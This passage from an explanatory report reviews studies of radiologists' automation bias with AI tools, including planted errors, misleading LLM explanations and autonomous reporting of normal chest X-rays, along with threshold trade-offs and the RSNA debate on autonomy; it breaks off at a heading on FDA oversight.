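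Researchers also need reliable labels to tell when the AI is wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without an imperfect AI. Measured against a public dataset's labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then reviewed the X-rays and found 23 too uncertain to classify. On the 27 clear ones, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. How the researchers treated the uncertain X-rays also changed whether the students seemed to rely on the AI too much or too little. Students are a poor stand-in for radiologists, but the same problem arises when someone has to decide whether the AI missed a faint shadow on a chest X-ray.

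### Chest X-rays with deliberately wrong results

Planting errors solves part of this problem, because the researchers decide in advance where the AI will be wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did this with 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. Radiologists read the set four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They read first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs.

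The researchers chose every "AI" result themselves, without using an AI. They labelled 4 X-rays with cancer "normal" and 8 without cancer "abnormal", and labelled the other 78 correctly. In two of the three AI sessions, they said that the AI's results would be kept in the patients' files, and in the third they said that they would delete them. In one of the two sessions with saved results, a box also marked the suspicious area on each X-ray labelled "abnormal". Six radiologists took part, but one saw through the cover story, so the researchers analysed only the other five radiologists' readings.

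| Session | Cancers missed when the label was "normal" | False alarms when the label was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The misses are strong evidence of automation bias, because the same radiologists had found nearly all of these cancers without AI. In the formula, a was between 21% and 33%, compared with about 3% unaided. If a were 33% in the earlier example, the pair would miss 51 scans, about half as many as the radiologist would miss unaided. A radiologist can therefore be clearly misled by the AI and still do better overall with it than without it.

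The exact figures are much less certain. Five radiologists read four X-rays each, for only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% figure ran from 21.5% to 46.9%. These readers normally found the cancers that the labels missed. A real AI may miss fainter cancers, so in practice a could be higher and the share due to automation bias lower. An experimenter also read each AI result aloud, which probably made it harder to ignore.

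Half of the readers' decisions on the 8 mislabelled normal X-rays were false alarms even without AI. These X-rays probably looked suspicious, and recommending a CT takes less certainty than diagnosing cancer. The rise to 80% or more with AI suggests that readers who were already in doubt recommended a CT when the AI seemed to confirm their suspicion.

Earlier experiments with mammograms had similar results. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older study by Alberdi and colleagues of computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's detection software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it indicated cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group who read without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to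 build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real software and real errors. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms on 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries, once with the software and once without. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm. The researchers first showed the radiologists five examples in which the software was right, and told them to look at its marks before the original images.

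| Readers | False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% | 228 → 164 seconds |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% | 157 → 126 seconds |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% | 154 → 118 seconds |

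The arrows show the change from reading without the software to reading with it. With the software, the residents were much less willing to dismiss false alarms, and recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of them instead of 9. They also found every aneurysm, whereas they missed almost a third without the software. With so few readers and scans, the fall in their specificity could be due to chance, but the change in how they rated the false alarms was probably too large to be.

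None of the scans contained an aneurysm that the software had missed, so the experiment can't give a value for a. Worryingly, though, many readers said they assumed the makers had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and they had little concern about aneurysms it might miss. Some also said that having AI results encourages complacency.

For bleeding, the Alabama study of triage software gives a rough upper limit on how often radiologists miss the bleeds that the software misses. Radiologists there missed 1.1% of bleeds when they had the software, so at most 1.1% were missed by both. If the software missed 10% of bleeds, the radiologists missed at most 11% of those (1.1 ÷ 10). If it missed 15%, like the Viz.ai detector described earlier, they missed at most about 7%.

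This suggests that the specialists in Alabama caught most of the bleeds the software missed, unless the study's reference standard also overlooked bleeds that both had missed. But those radiologists wrote their own reports, while a radiologist checking an AI draft that missed a bleed reads a finished text that says there is no bleeding.

### When the error is in the draft

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, a language model, to write complete simulated drafts from the original reports of 20 chest CTs, and to add one to three errors to half of the drafts. One qualified radiologist and two residents then reported the scans, sometimes starting from a draft and sometimes from a standard template that described a normal scan.

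The median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when radiologists started from a draft and 0.38 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Acosta and colleagues take this as a promising sign that readers stayed accurate despite the planted errors. But only about 15 of the 30 assisted reports began with a wrong draft, far too few to show how often the planted errors remained in the final reports.

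The comparison also favoured the drafts because the unassisted readers started from a normal template, which omits every abnormality on the scan, so they were correcting a misleading text too. The reporting program also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether real or not. This would help a reader spot an invented nodule, but the program could not highlight a nodule the draft had left out. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which sells drafting software.

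*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which six residents and two medical students in Aachen each read 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways: writing free text, filling in a template, and correcting a template that AI had already filled in. The researchers scored agreement with a panel of six radiologists on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

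| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Rapid eye movements on the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |

The readers' eyes moved across the X-ray less than half as much with the AI-filled template as with free text. Most of this drop also occurred with the empty template, and the further drop with AI was not statistically significant. Fewer eye movements don't necessarily mean a worse search, because a reader who writes free text has to keep looking back and forth between the image and the text.

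The AI alone agreed with the panel more closely, at 0.81, than the readers who used it. Some of the readers' changes to its entries must have made the report worse, which is the kind of error that b measures. The researchers had trained the AI on X-rays from the same hospital, so it may do worse at other hospitals. The overall agreement score also doesn't measure how the readers did on the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

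A newer experiment suggests that well-argued text makes errors harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, which Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases using suggestions and explanations from language models. One model, given a radiologist's description of the images, was right 76% of the time. An older model, given only the images and the clinical details, was right 27% of the time.

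Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a woman had a rare tumour of the lung's lining, but the model's output included a persuasive explanation for a different tumour, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. An AI-drafted chest report with precise measurements and confident comparisons could have a similar effect, though these readers were choosing between diagnoses, not editing a report.

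### Why accurate AI may not make radiologists more accurate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, which found no average benefit from showing radiologists the AI's estimates. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated how likely it was that each chest X-ray showed various abnormalities, sometimes with access to the AI's estimate. The main analysis covers two broad groups of abnormality, those in the lungs and those in the central part of the chest, including the heart. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with accuracy measured against the assessments of a panel of five specialists.

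The radiologists did pay attention to the AI. When they could see its estimates, the gap between those and their own shrank by 18.3%. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. An invented case shows how the second mistake can mislead even a sceptical reader. Suppose 10% of patients have a particular abnormality, and a faint shadow makes it six times as likely in terms of odds:

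- From the shadow alone, the radiologist should estimate odds of 1:9 × 6 = 6:9, or 40%.
- The AI responds to the same shadow and also gives 40%. It has added no new information, so the right answer is still 40%.
- A radiologist who counts the AI as independent evidence multiplies by six again, giving odds of 36:9, or 80%.
- One who gives the AI only half weight multiplies by the square root of six, and still arrives at about 62%.

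This helps reconcile the experiment with the studies of automation bias. Radiologists can undervalue AI on average and still accept its mistakes on particular scans, especially when a mistake comes from a feature they already found suspicious. The AI in this experiment was an older model that gave only probabilities, so a current drafting system might have a different average effect.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 kinds of abnormality. On a scale of 0 to 100, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Errors that large barely affected the average because they occurred in only 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 readings in the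 most accurate group.

AI estimates that were too high did more harm than estimates that were too low by the same amount. When the AI's estimate was moderately too low, the radiologists became more accurate, possibly because many of them had set their own estimate too high and the AI pulled it down. For the largest underestimates, which are closest to a missed finding, the radiologists' error rose by an estimated 3.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from a 2.4-point improvement to a 9.5-point worsening. These results are more reassuring than those Bernstein and colleagues found with planted errors, but they don't rule out a serious effect when AI clearly misses something.

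### Are juniors misled more than seniors?

Experiments on wrong advice mostly find that more experienced readers are less likely to follow it. In Munich, false alarms swayed the residents but didn't change the neuroradiologists' ratings. In Song's experiment, greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half (odds ratio 0.54). But experience protects readers only partly. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the most experienced readers still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Bernstein's six radiologists had 1 to 14 years of experience, so inexperience can't explain all their errors.

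Yu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that neither years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging nor previous use of AI predicted which radiologists benefited from it. But they measured the overall effect, which combines the scans where AI helps with those where it misleads. The Munich residents gained more than their seniors when the software was right and lost more when it was wrong, so the two groups could look alike on such a measure. Yu and colleagues also studied working radiologists, with a median of six years' experience, so their result is weak evidence about residents.

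A radiologist who does unusually badly on a set of X-rays through bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided skill and benefit from AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more. When they used separate sets of X-rays, the link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant. The same effect may explain findings that AI helps weaker radiologists most, if those studies measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays.

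A teaching hospital has some reason to be cautious about giving AI drafts to residents. Residents stand to gain the most from a correct draft but are also the most likely to leave a wrong one unchanged. When they do, the attending sees a report in which the AI and the resident appear to agree. An attending who doesn't know that the resident saw the AI's answer first could mistake this agreement for two independent opinions. That would repeat the double-counting mistake that Agarwal and colleagues describe.

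### Is a colleague's error easier to catch?

An attending who overreads a resident's report can also be misled by it, so the question for AI oversight is whether people check a machine more or less carefully than a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Other research the paper summarises suggests that people penalise a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same error rate.

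Breast screening allows a more direct comparison, because in some countries two readers examine every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, from January 2026, the first reader was sometimes AI and sometimes a person. When the first read was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that read came from AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

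That is good news for oversight of AI, but final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers may have been suspicious of AI because it was new to them, and they might check it less carefully after a few months of mostly correct results.

### Do the proposed safeguards work?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. If so, departments could reduce it by changing how radiologists receive the AI's output.

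**Reading the scan before seeing the AI.** *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start with others who first had to record a provisional answer. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Recording an answer first may therefore lower a but raise b. In the earlier example, suppose it halved a from 60% to 30% and raised b from 2% to 5%. The pair would miss 75 scans (30 + 45) instead of 78. The improvement is small because the AI flags nine times as many abnormal scans as it misses. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's estimate only after they had assessed the X-ray without it, and found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

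The extra time needed to read a scan before seeing the AI's output is clearer than the benefit. Kim's readers looked at the AI's marks first and saved an average of 43 seconds per scan. Finishing their own reading first would lose them that saving, about 22 minutes over 30 scans, and they would need more time to check the AI. Agarwal's radiologists took about 4% longer when they had the AI's estimate, roughly 7 seconds per patient. With a draft report, most of the saving comes from not having to write the text, so radiologists who only noted a quick provisional answer before seeing the draft might keep part of it. Reading first could also influence jurors if a missed finding led to a lawsuit, which may give hospitals another reason to prefer it.

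In Song's experiment, readers handled the AI's suggestions better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). Agarwal's results suggest that a department could avoid some harm by hiding uncertain estimates. But neither showing the AI's confidence nor hiding uncertain estimates would help much with a confident miss. If the AI gives a 3% probability of a nodule on an X-ray that shows one, its apparent confidence makes the error more convincing.

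Knowing that AI makes errors is not enough to prevent automation bias. Bernstein and colleagues correctly told their radiologists how accurate the supposed programs were. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants performance figures and 50 worked examples, then tested their understanding. The radiologists in both experiments still made the mistakes described above. But everyone in each experiment received the same information, so the results can't show whether they would have done worse without it. An error rate for the type of finding the radiologist is assessing might be more useful than an overall score.

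In Bernstein's study, boxes marking the image region behind each AI statement appeared to reduce missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% on X-rays the AI had wrongly labelled normal, even though those X-rays had no boxes. The researchers suggest that the boxes made the other X-rays quicker to check, which left radiologists more energy to search the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times. The boxes did not clearly reduce false alarms.

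Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) propose linking statements in full reports to the measurements and image regions that support them, in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*. They work for a company, Xylemed, and present a design without clinical results. With these links, a radiologist could click on "8 mm nodule" and see at once that the mark lies on a blood vessel. But Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that statements of normal findings may have no specific image region to link to. If a draft wrongly described the lungs as clear, the radiologist would still have to search both lungs, so links should help more with false alarms than with misses.

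A minimum reading time would stop radiologists from signing drafts almost as soon as they open them. The evidence for it is indirect and doesn't favour a single limit. In Munich, the more experienced readers were both faster and more accurate, so a uniform limit would slow down the people who needed it least. In Aachen, readers were fastest and agreed with the panel most often when they used the AI-filled template.

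A strict minimum reading time would cancel out the time that AI drafts save. If Northwestern had required radiologists to spend at least 189 seconds on each X-ray, their average before they had drafts, it would have lost more than the 29 seconds it saved, because radiologists would also have had to slow down on the X-rays they used to finish faster. A much lower minimum would add little time, but would catch only the most careless signatures. Even then, a radiologist could spend the extra seconds rereading the draft without looking at the part of the image where the AI had missed something.

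## Can AI report a scan that no radiologist reviews?

If careful checking uses up most of the time that AI saves, a department might do better to stop checking the scans where a radiologist adds least. In the narrowest version, the software issues the final report only for chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads all the others.

The best-known product of this kind is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. According to Oxipit, if the software finds an X-ray normal with high confidence, it writes a normal report, sends it to the hospital's information system and removes the X-ray from the radiologists' worklist. If it can't rule out an abnormality, a radiologist reads the X-ray as usual. Writing only normal reports is a much smaller task than drafting full ones, and a normal report needs no measurements or comparisons that the software might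 hallucinate.

ChestLink has European CE Class IIb certification, which allows sales within the European Economic Area. Sectra (2026), the Swedish company that completed its purchase of Oxipit in April, says the certification is the first for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. In March, Sectra was still working on approvals for other markets.

### Where to set the threshold

Software like this scores each X-ray for how likely it is to be abnormal, and X-rays that score below a chosen threshold automatically get a normal report. With a low threshold, the software misses little disease but leaves most normal X-rays for radiologists to read. Raising the threshold reduces the radiologists' work, but the software then misses more disease.

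Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They collected chest X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who could not see the AI's output, judged 1,231 of the X-rays "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable", a label that allowed some predefined minor findings. The researchers used a commercial AI product outside its approved purpose. It scored 85 possible findings on each X-ray, and they used the highest score as the score for the whole image.

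The last two columns below follow from the study's figures.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Mistakes among cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | About 1 | 1 in 180 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | About 12 | 1 in 30 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | About 25 | 1 in 16 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets the AI clear 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds about 11 misses, or one for every 15 extra X-rays cleared. Lowering it again to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 more misses, or one for about every 3. A department could reasonably accept the first change and reject the second.

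The 99.9% row is based on a single missed X-ray, so the true miss rate there could be several times higher. The researchers also set the thresholds using the same X-rays they used to measure the results, whereas a hospital has to set its threshold before it sees new patients. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that another product's accuracy varied between hospitals, so a threshold that gives 99% sensitivity in Copenhagen may not do so elsewhere.

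### How the AI's misses compared with the radiologists'

The original radiology reports had identified 87.2% of the remarkable X-rays and missed 158. Plesner's team set the AI to miss the same number, and a chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the original report. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor immediately, checked whether someone had already acted on the finding, or stated in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging.

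| Severity of miss | AI | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

At equal sensitivity, the AI made almost twice as many critical misses as the radiologists. In the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests this is because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the AI does not. Some of the radiologists' "misses" may also have been harmless findings that they chose to leave out. The AI matched the radiologists' rate of critical misses only at a sensitivity of 95.4% or more. All three thresholds in the first table are stricter, so the AI made fewer critical misses there than the radiologists.

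Even so, using the AI wouldn't necessarily reduce how much disease a hospital misses. The X-rays that the AI doesn't clear go to radiologists, who would presumably miss the same ones as before. At 99.0% sensitivity, the AI wrongly clears 12 X-rays. The department would still miss 158 in total if radiologists would have missed all 12 anyway, and 170 if they would have caught all 12. The total can fall below 158 only if radiologists read the remaining X-rays better, perhaps because they have more time. Issuing these reports without a radiologist sets *a* to 100% in the earlier formula for review.

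Two patients from the study show the difference. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT, but the AI would have cleared her X-ray at the 98.0% threshold. A 30-year-old woman had enlarged lymph nodes that the radiologist missed and the AI picked up at every threshold. Under a scheme like ChestLink's, though, the AI would only have passed her X-ray to a radiologist, who might have missed the nodes again.

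### ChestLink and the newer evidence

A year earlier, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested ChestLink on 1,529 X-rays, also from Danish hospitals in January 2020. It identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and 616 of the 617 critical ones. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

The figure is low partly because this study defined normal more strictly than the later one. It did not allow even chronic changes or anatomical variations, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals adopt such software, because the definition affects how much work the software removes and what a "normal" report means to the doctor who receives it.

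The setting matters too. In the Danish hospitals, 37% of X-rays were unremarkable. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) found that 88% were normal in a British sample from general practice and outpatient clinics. Equally accurate software would clear many more X-rays in the British sample and make fewer mistakes. A retrospective Finnish study of primary care patients fits this pattern. Oxipit reports that ChestLink had 99.8% sensitivity and 36.4% specificity on 9,579 X-rays, which works out to clearing about 18% of the workload.

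ChestLink is also in use in hospitals and clinics. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes its installation at a clinic in Kaunas for health checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. This is probably one of the safer places to start, because most of these people are healthy. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays in preventive screening are abnormal.

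Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested the software retrospectively and prospectively on about 20,000 X-rays in total. According to a case study published by Oxipit, it could report 15–20% of them as normal with a sensitivity of 99.9%. Leiden's radiologists and residents read 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and used to spend three or four minutes on each, so leaving that share to the software would save about 35 to 80 minutes a day. A physician still validates the results because the hospital understands Dutch and European law to require it.

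Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a different product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. They ran it silently for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites in Britain, so its output did not affect any patient's care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal, with a sensitivity of 97%. Radiologists' reports seemed to contradict about 750 of these classifications. After setting aside 412 cases in which the study's text-reading software had mislabelled the radiologist's report, experts found that the AI had made 31 clinically significant misses.

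Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But only the 12,422 cleared patients would have gone without a radiologist's review, and the rate among them is 0.25%. As in the resident studies, this count leaves out anything both readers missed, so the true rate may be higher.

Whether 1 in 400 is acceptable depends partly on how long patients would otherwise wait for a report. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days. If having AI report the normal X-rays let radiologists reach the others weeks sooner, some patients would benefit from an earlier diagnosis. None of these studies measured that benefit, and none followed patients whose X-rays no radiologist had seen.

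### Giving AI and radiologists separate jobs

In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue more broadly for dividing the work between AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar explains the argument in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In their view, giving both the same task often wastes the strengths of each, because radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar describes both automation bias and "automation neglect", in which radiologists ignore the AI when it is right. Agarwal's experiment, in which accurate AI brought radiologists no benefit on average, supports this view.

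Rajpurkar and Topol propose role separation, in which AI or the radiologist handles a whole task. In the AI-first version, AI starts the work, for example by gathering relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first version, the radiologist interprets the scan, and AI writes the report and suggests follow-up. In the third version, case allocation, the department sends some scans to AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. ChestLink is an example of case allocation in which AI alone handles only normal X-rays.

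A hospital could switch between these arrangements. Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre that has AI review chest X-rays first overnight but puts the doctor first when residents are learning. Putting the doctor first prevents automation bias, since the radiologist has no AI opinion to follow, but it also gives up the chance that AI will notice something the radiologist missed. If AI reads the images first and a radiologist then checks them, their work is no longer really separate, and the problems of reviewing a preliminary read return.

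Deciding which scans radiologists read has the clearest effect on their workload. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which radiologists still read every chest X-ray, with AI assistance. They saved an average of 1.5 seconds per X-ray, or about 7.8 hours over 18,680 X-rays, and saved time only on those where the AI found nothing. Much larger savings would require radiologists to stop opening those X-rays.

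But separation is only partial. Storey's software left 80% of X-rays for radiologists, who reported 43% of those as normal. A radiologist who knows the AI could not clear an X-ray might be more inclined to find something wrong with it.

Rajpurkar and Topol do not support complete automation. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and Rajpurkar expects the discussion to change once AI can handle the range of work a senior resident does. Some hospital leaders want to move faster. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace many radiologists if regulations allowed it. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, responded that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient deaths.

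### The RSNA debate

Two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated the question at RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025. Saurabh Jha argued for autonomous reporting and Warren Gefter against it.

Jha mainly argued that a chest X-ray is now mostly a measurement rather than a diagnosis. Doctors often order one to check that a tube is in the right place or that yesterday's treatment is working. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha compared the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist confirms. Jha thinks a report on a portable X-ray needs to give only the position of any tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed.

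Those three items are harder than they sound. Audience members pointed out that AI would have to learn the correct position and possible complications of a huge variety of tubes and devices. One of the critical misses in Plesner's study was a catheter that may have entered the wrong vein. The AI would have cleared that scan at the 98.0% threshold, and the radiologist's report had also missed the problem. When Northwestern tested its drafting system for unexpected collapsed lungs, the system missed 9 of 33.

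Gefter argued that AI lacks the reasoning and understanding of context needed to interpret complicated cases. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the chest X-ray is normal. The AI's report could be right about the image and still reassure the doctor too much. If the X-ray is only a data point, as Jha believes, the treating doctor should put it in context. That is realistic in intensive care, where the team knows the patient well, but a family doctor may rely on the radiologist's advice about what to do next.

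Rare diseases are another reason for radiologists to review scans. A condition that appears on 1 in 10,000 chest X-rays would appear about six times in Storey's study and probably not at all in Plesner's, so even a large trial provides little evidence about whether AI would catch it. A radiologist may not recognise the disease either, but can notice that something looks strange and ask for another scan. Software that scores a fixed list of findings might give the same X-ray a low score on all of them.

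Gefter was also worried about drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as a hospital's patients, scanners or reporting standards change. Laboratories can check a blood analyser against samples with known values. Gefter said that autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous drift detection, which does not yet exist. Drift is harder to detect without review, because radiologists can't notice errors in X-rays they don't see. Jha responded that radiologists should move into quality control, monitoring the system without checking each X-ray. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI clears. At the rate in Storey's study, they would have to read about 400 to find one significant miss.

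Jha questioned whether joint reading was any safer. According to Klenske, who covered the debate for RSNA, Jha said that some studies found chest radiologists did worse with AI, and that there is little reason to use it if a radiologist has to check every X-ray. Gefter replied that radiologists and AI make different kinds of error and can compensate for each other's. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also describes their errors as only partly overlapping. In an interview with AuntMinnie, Gefter claimed that neither can outperform a partnership of the two "if it's done right". The experiments on automation bias show that the partnership's performance depends heavily on how the two work together.

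The two disagreed less about normal X-rays than their positions suggest. Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying X-rays with no disease that needs action, or screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. He even proposed a form of case allocation, in which AI reads the cases where its certainty is high and passes the others to a radiologist. They disagreed mainly about abnormal X-rays, where the evidence favours Gefter for now. SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company exploring autonomous chest reports, says that training a drafting model on its own patients raised the model's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, which means it would still miss about one nodule in five.

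RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports that 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll sided with Gefter. Eun Kyoung Hong, who judged the debate, compared four models that draft reports and found that radiologists accepted between 28% and 67% of the drafts. She would not let AI report scans on its own until it produces no hallucinations, gives consistent findings and has a clear legal framework. The first condition is stricter than the standard radiologists meet, since Lim and colleagues also found unsupported statements in 0.1% of radiologists' reports.

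Even if AI cleared only X-rays that were truly normal, radiologists would be left with a worklist containing few normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues warn that such a worklist would be more tiring and could shift radiologists' sense of what normal looks like. Residents would also have less practice at calling an X-ray normal, which can be harder than spotting disease. Patients may object too. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

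### Why the results don't carry over to head CT

The Danish and British studies tested only chest X-rays, and a mistake on a head CT can do harm much faster. If software misses a small lung tumour in a family doctor's patient, the delay may be serious, but the patient might return with the same cough in a few weeks. If it wrongly clears the man who fell, the emergency department may send him home within the hour, still bleeding. Some chest findings are just as urgent, so an emergency chest X-ray also carries more risk than one from a routine health check.

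The gain in speed would be smaller too, because a resident on call already reads an urgent head CT soon after the scan, whereas an outpatient's chest X-ray can wait for weeks. But the saving in work could be larger, since a normal brain CT takes about 8 minutes to read, roughly twice as long as a chest X-ray at Leiden.

Developers often quote the negative predictive value, the share of scans cleared by the software that don't have the finding. When the finding is rare, this value can make unsafe software look safe. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where the value was 99.7% for collapsed lung. Only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them.

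The same thing happens with bleeding. The Viz.ai detector described earlier missed 15% of bleeds, yet about 98.5% of the scans it did not flag had no bleed, because only 9% of all the scans showed one. If the hospital had reported every unflagged scan as normal, about 1 in 67 of those patients would have had an undetected bleed. In a trauma centre where 20% of scans show bleeding, the same accuracy would give about 1 in 27.

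A missed bleed is also likely to matter more than the average miss on a chest X-ray. Of the 158 X-rays that the Danish radiologists missed, 100 had findings that would not have changed the patient's care. A hospital would therefore want a much stricter threshold for head CT, and the chest studies can't show how many normal head scans the software could still clear at that threshold. A scan without bleeding may still show a fracture or a tumour, and a stroke may not be visible on a plain CT in the first few hours.

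The morning overread gives a hospital a second chance to find a bleed that a resident missed. If the software issued the only report, nobody would be scheduled to check the scan for a bleed it missed.

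## Can AI be tested and supervised as trainees are?

Examiners test what a radiology resident knows, and the residency program decides when the resident may work alone. Attendings review the resident's reads and send back corrections, and a resident who keeps making the same mistake gets extra training or comes off the call rota. The program oversees all of these checks. Most of them have some counterpart for AI, but regulators, manufacturers and hospitals each run part of the process and don't always coordinate.

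### The FDA's discussion paper

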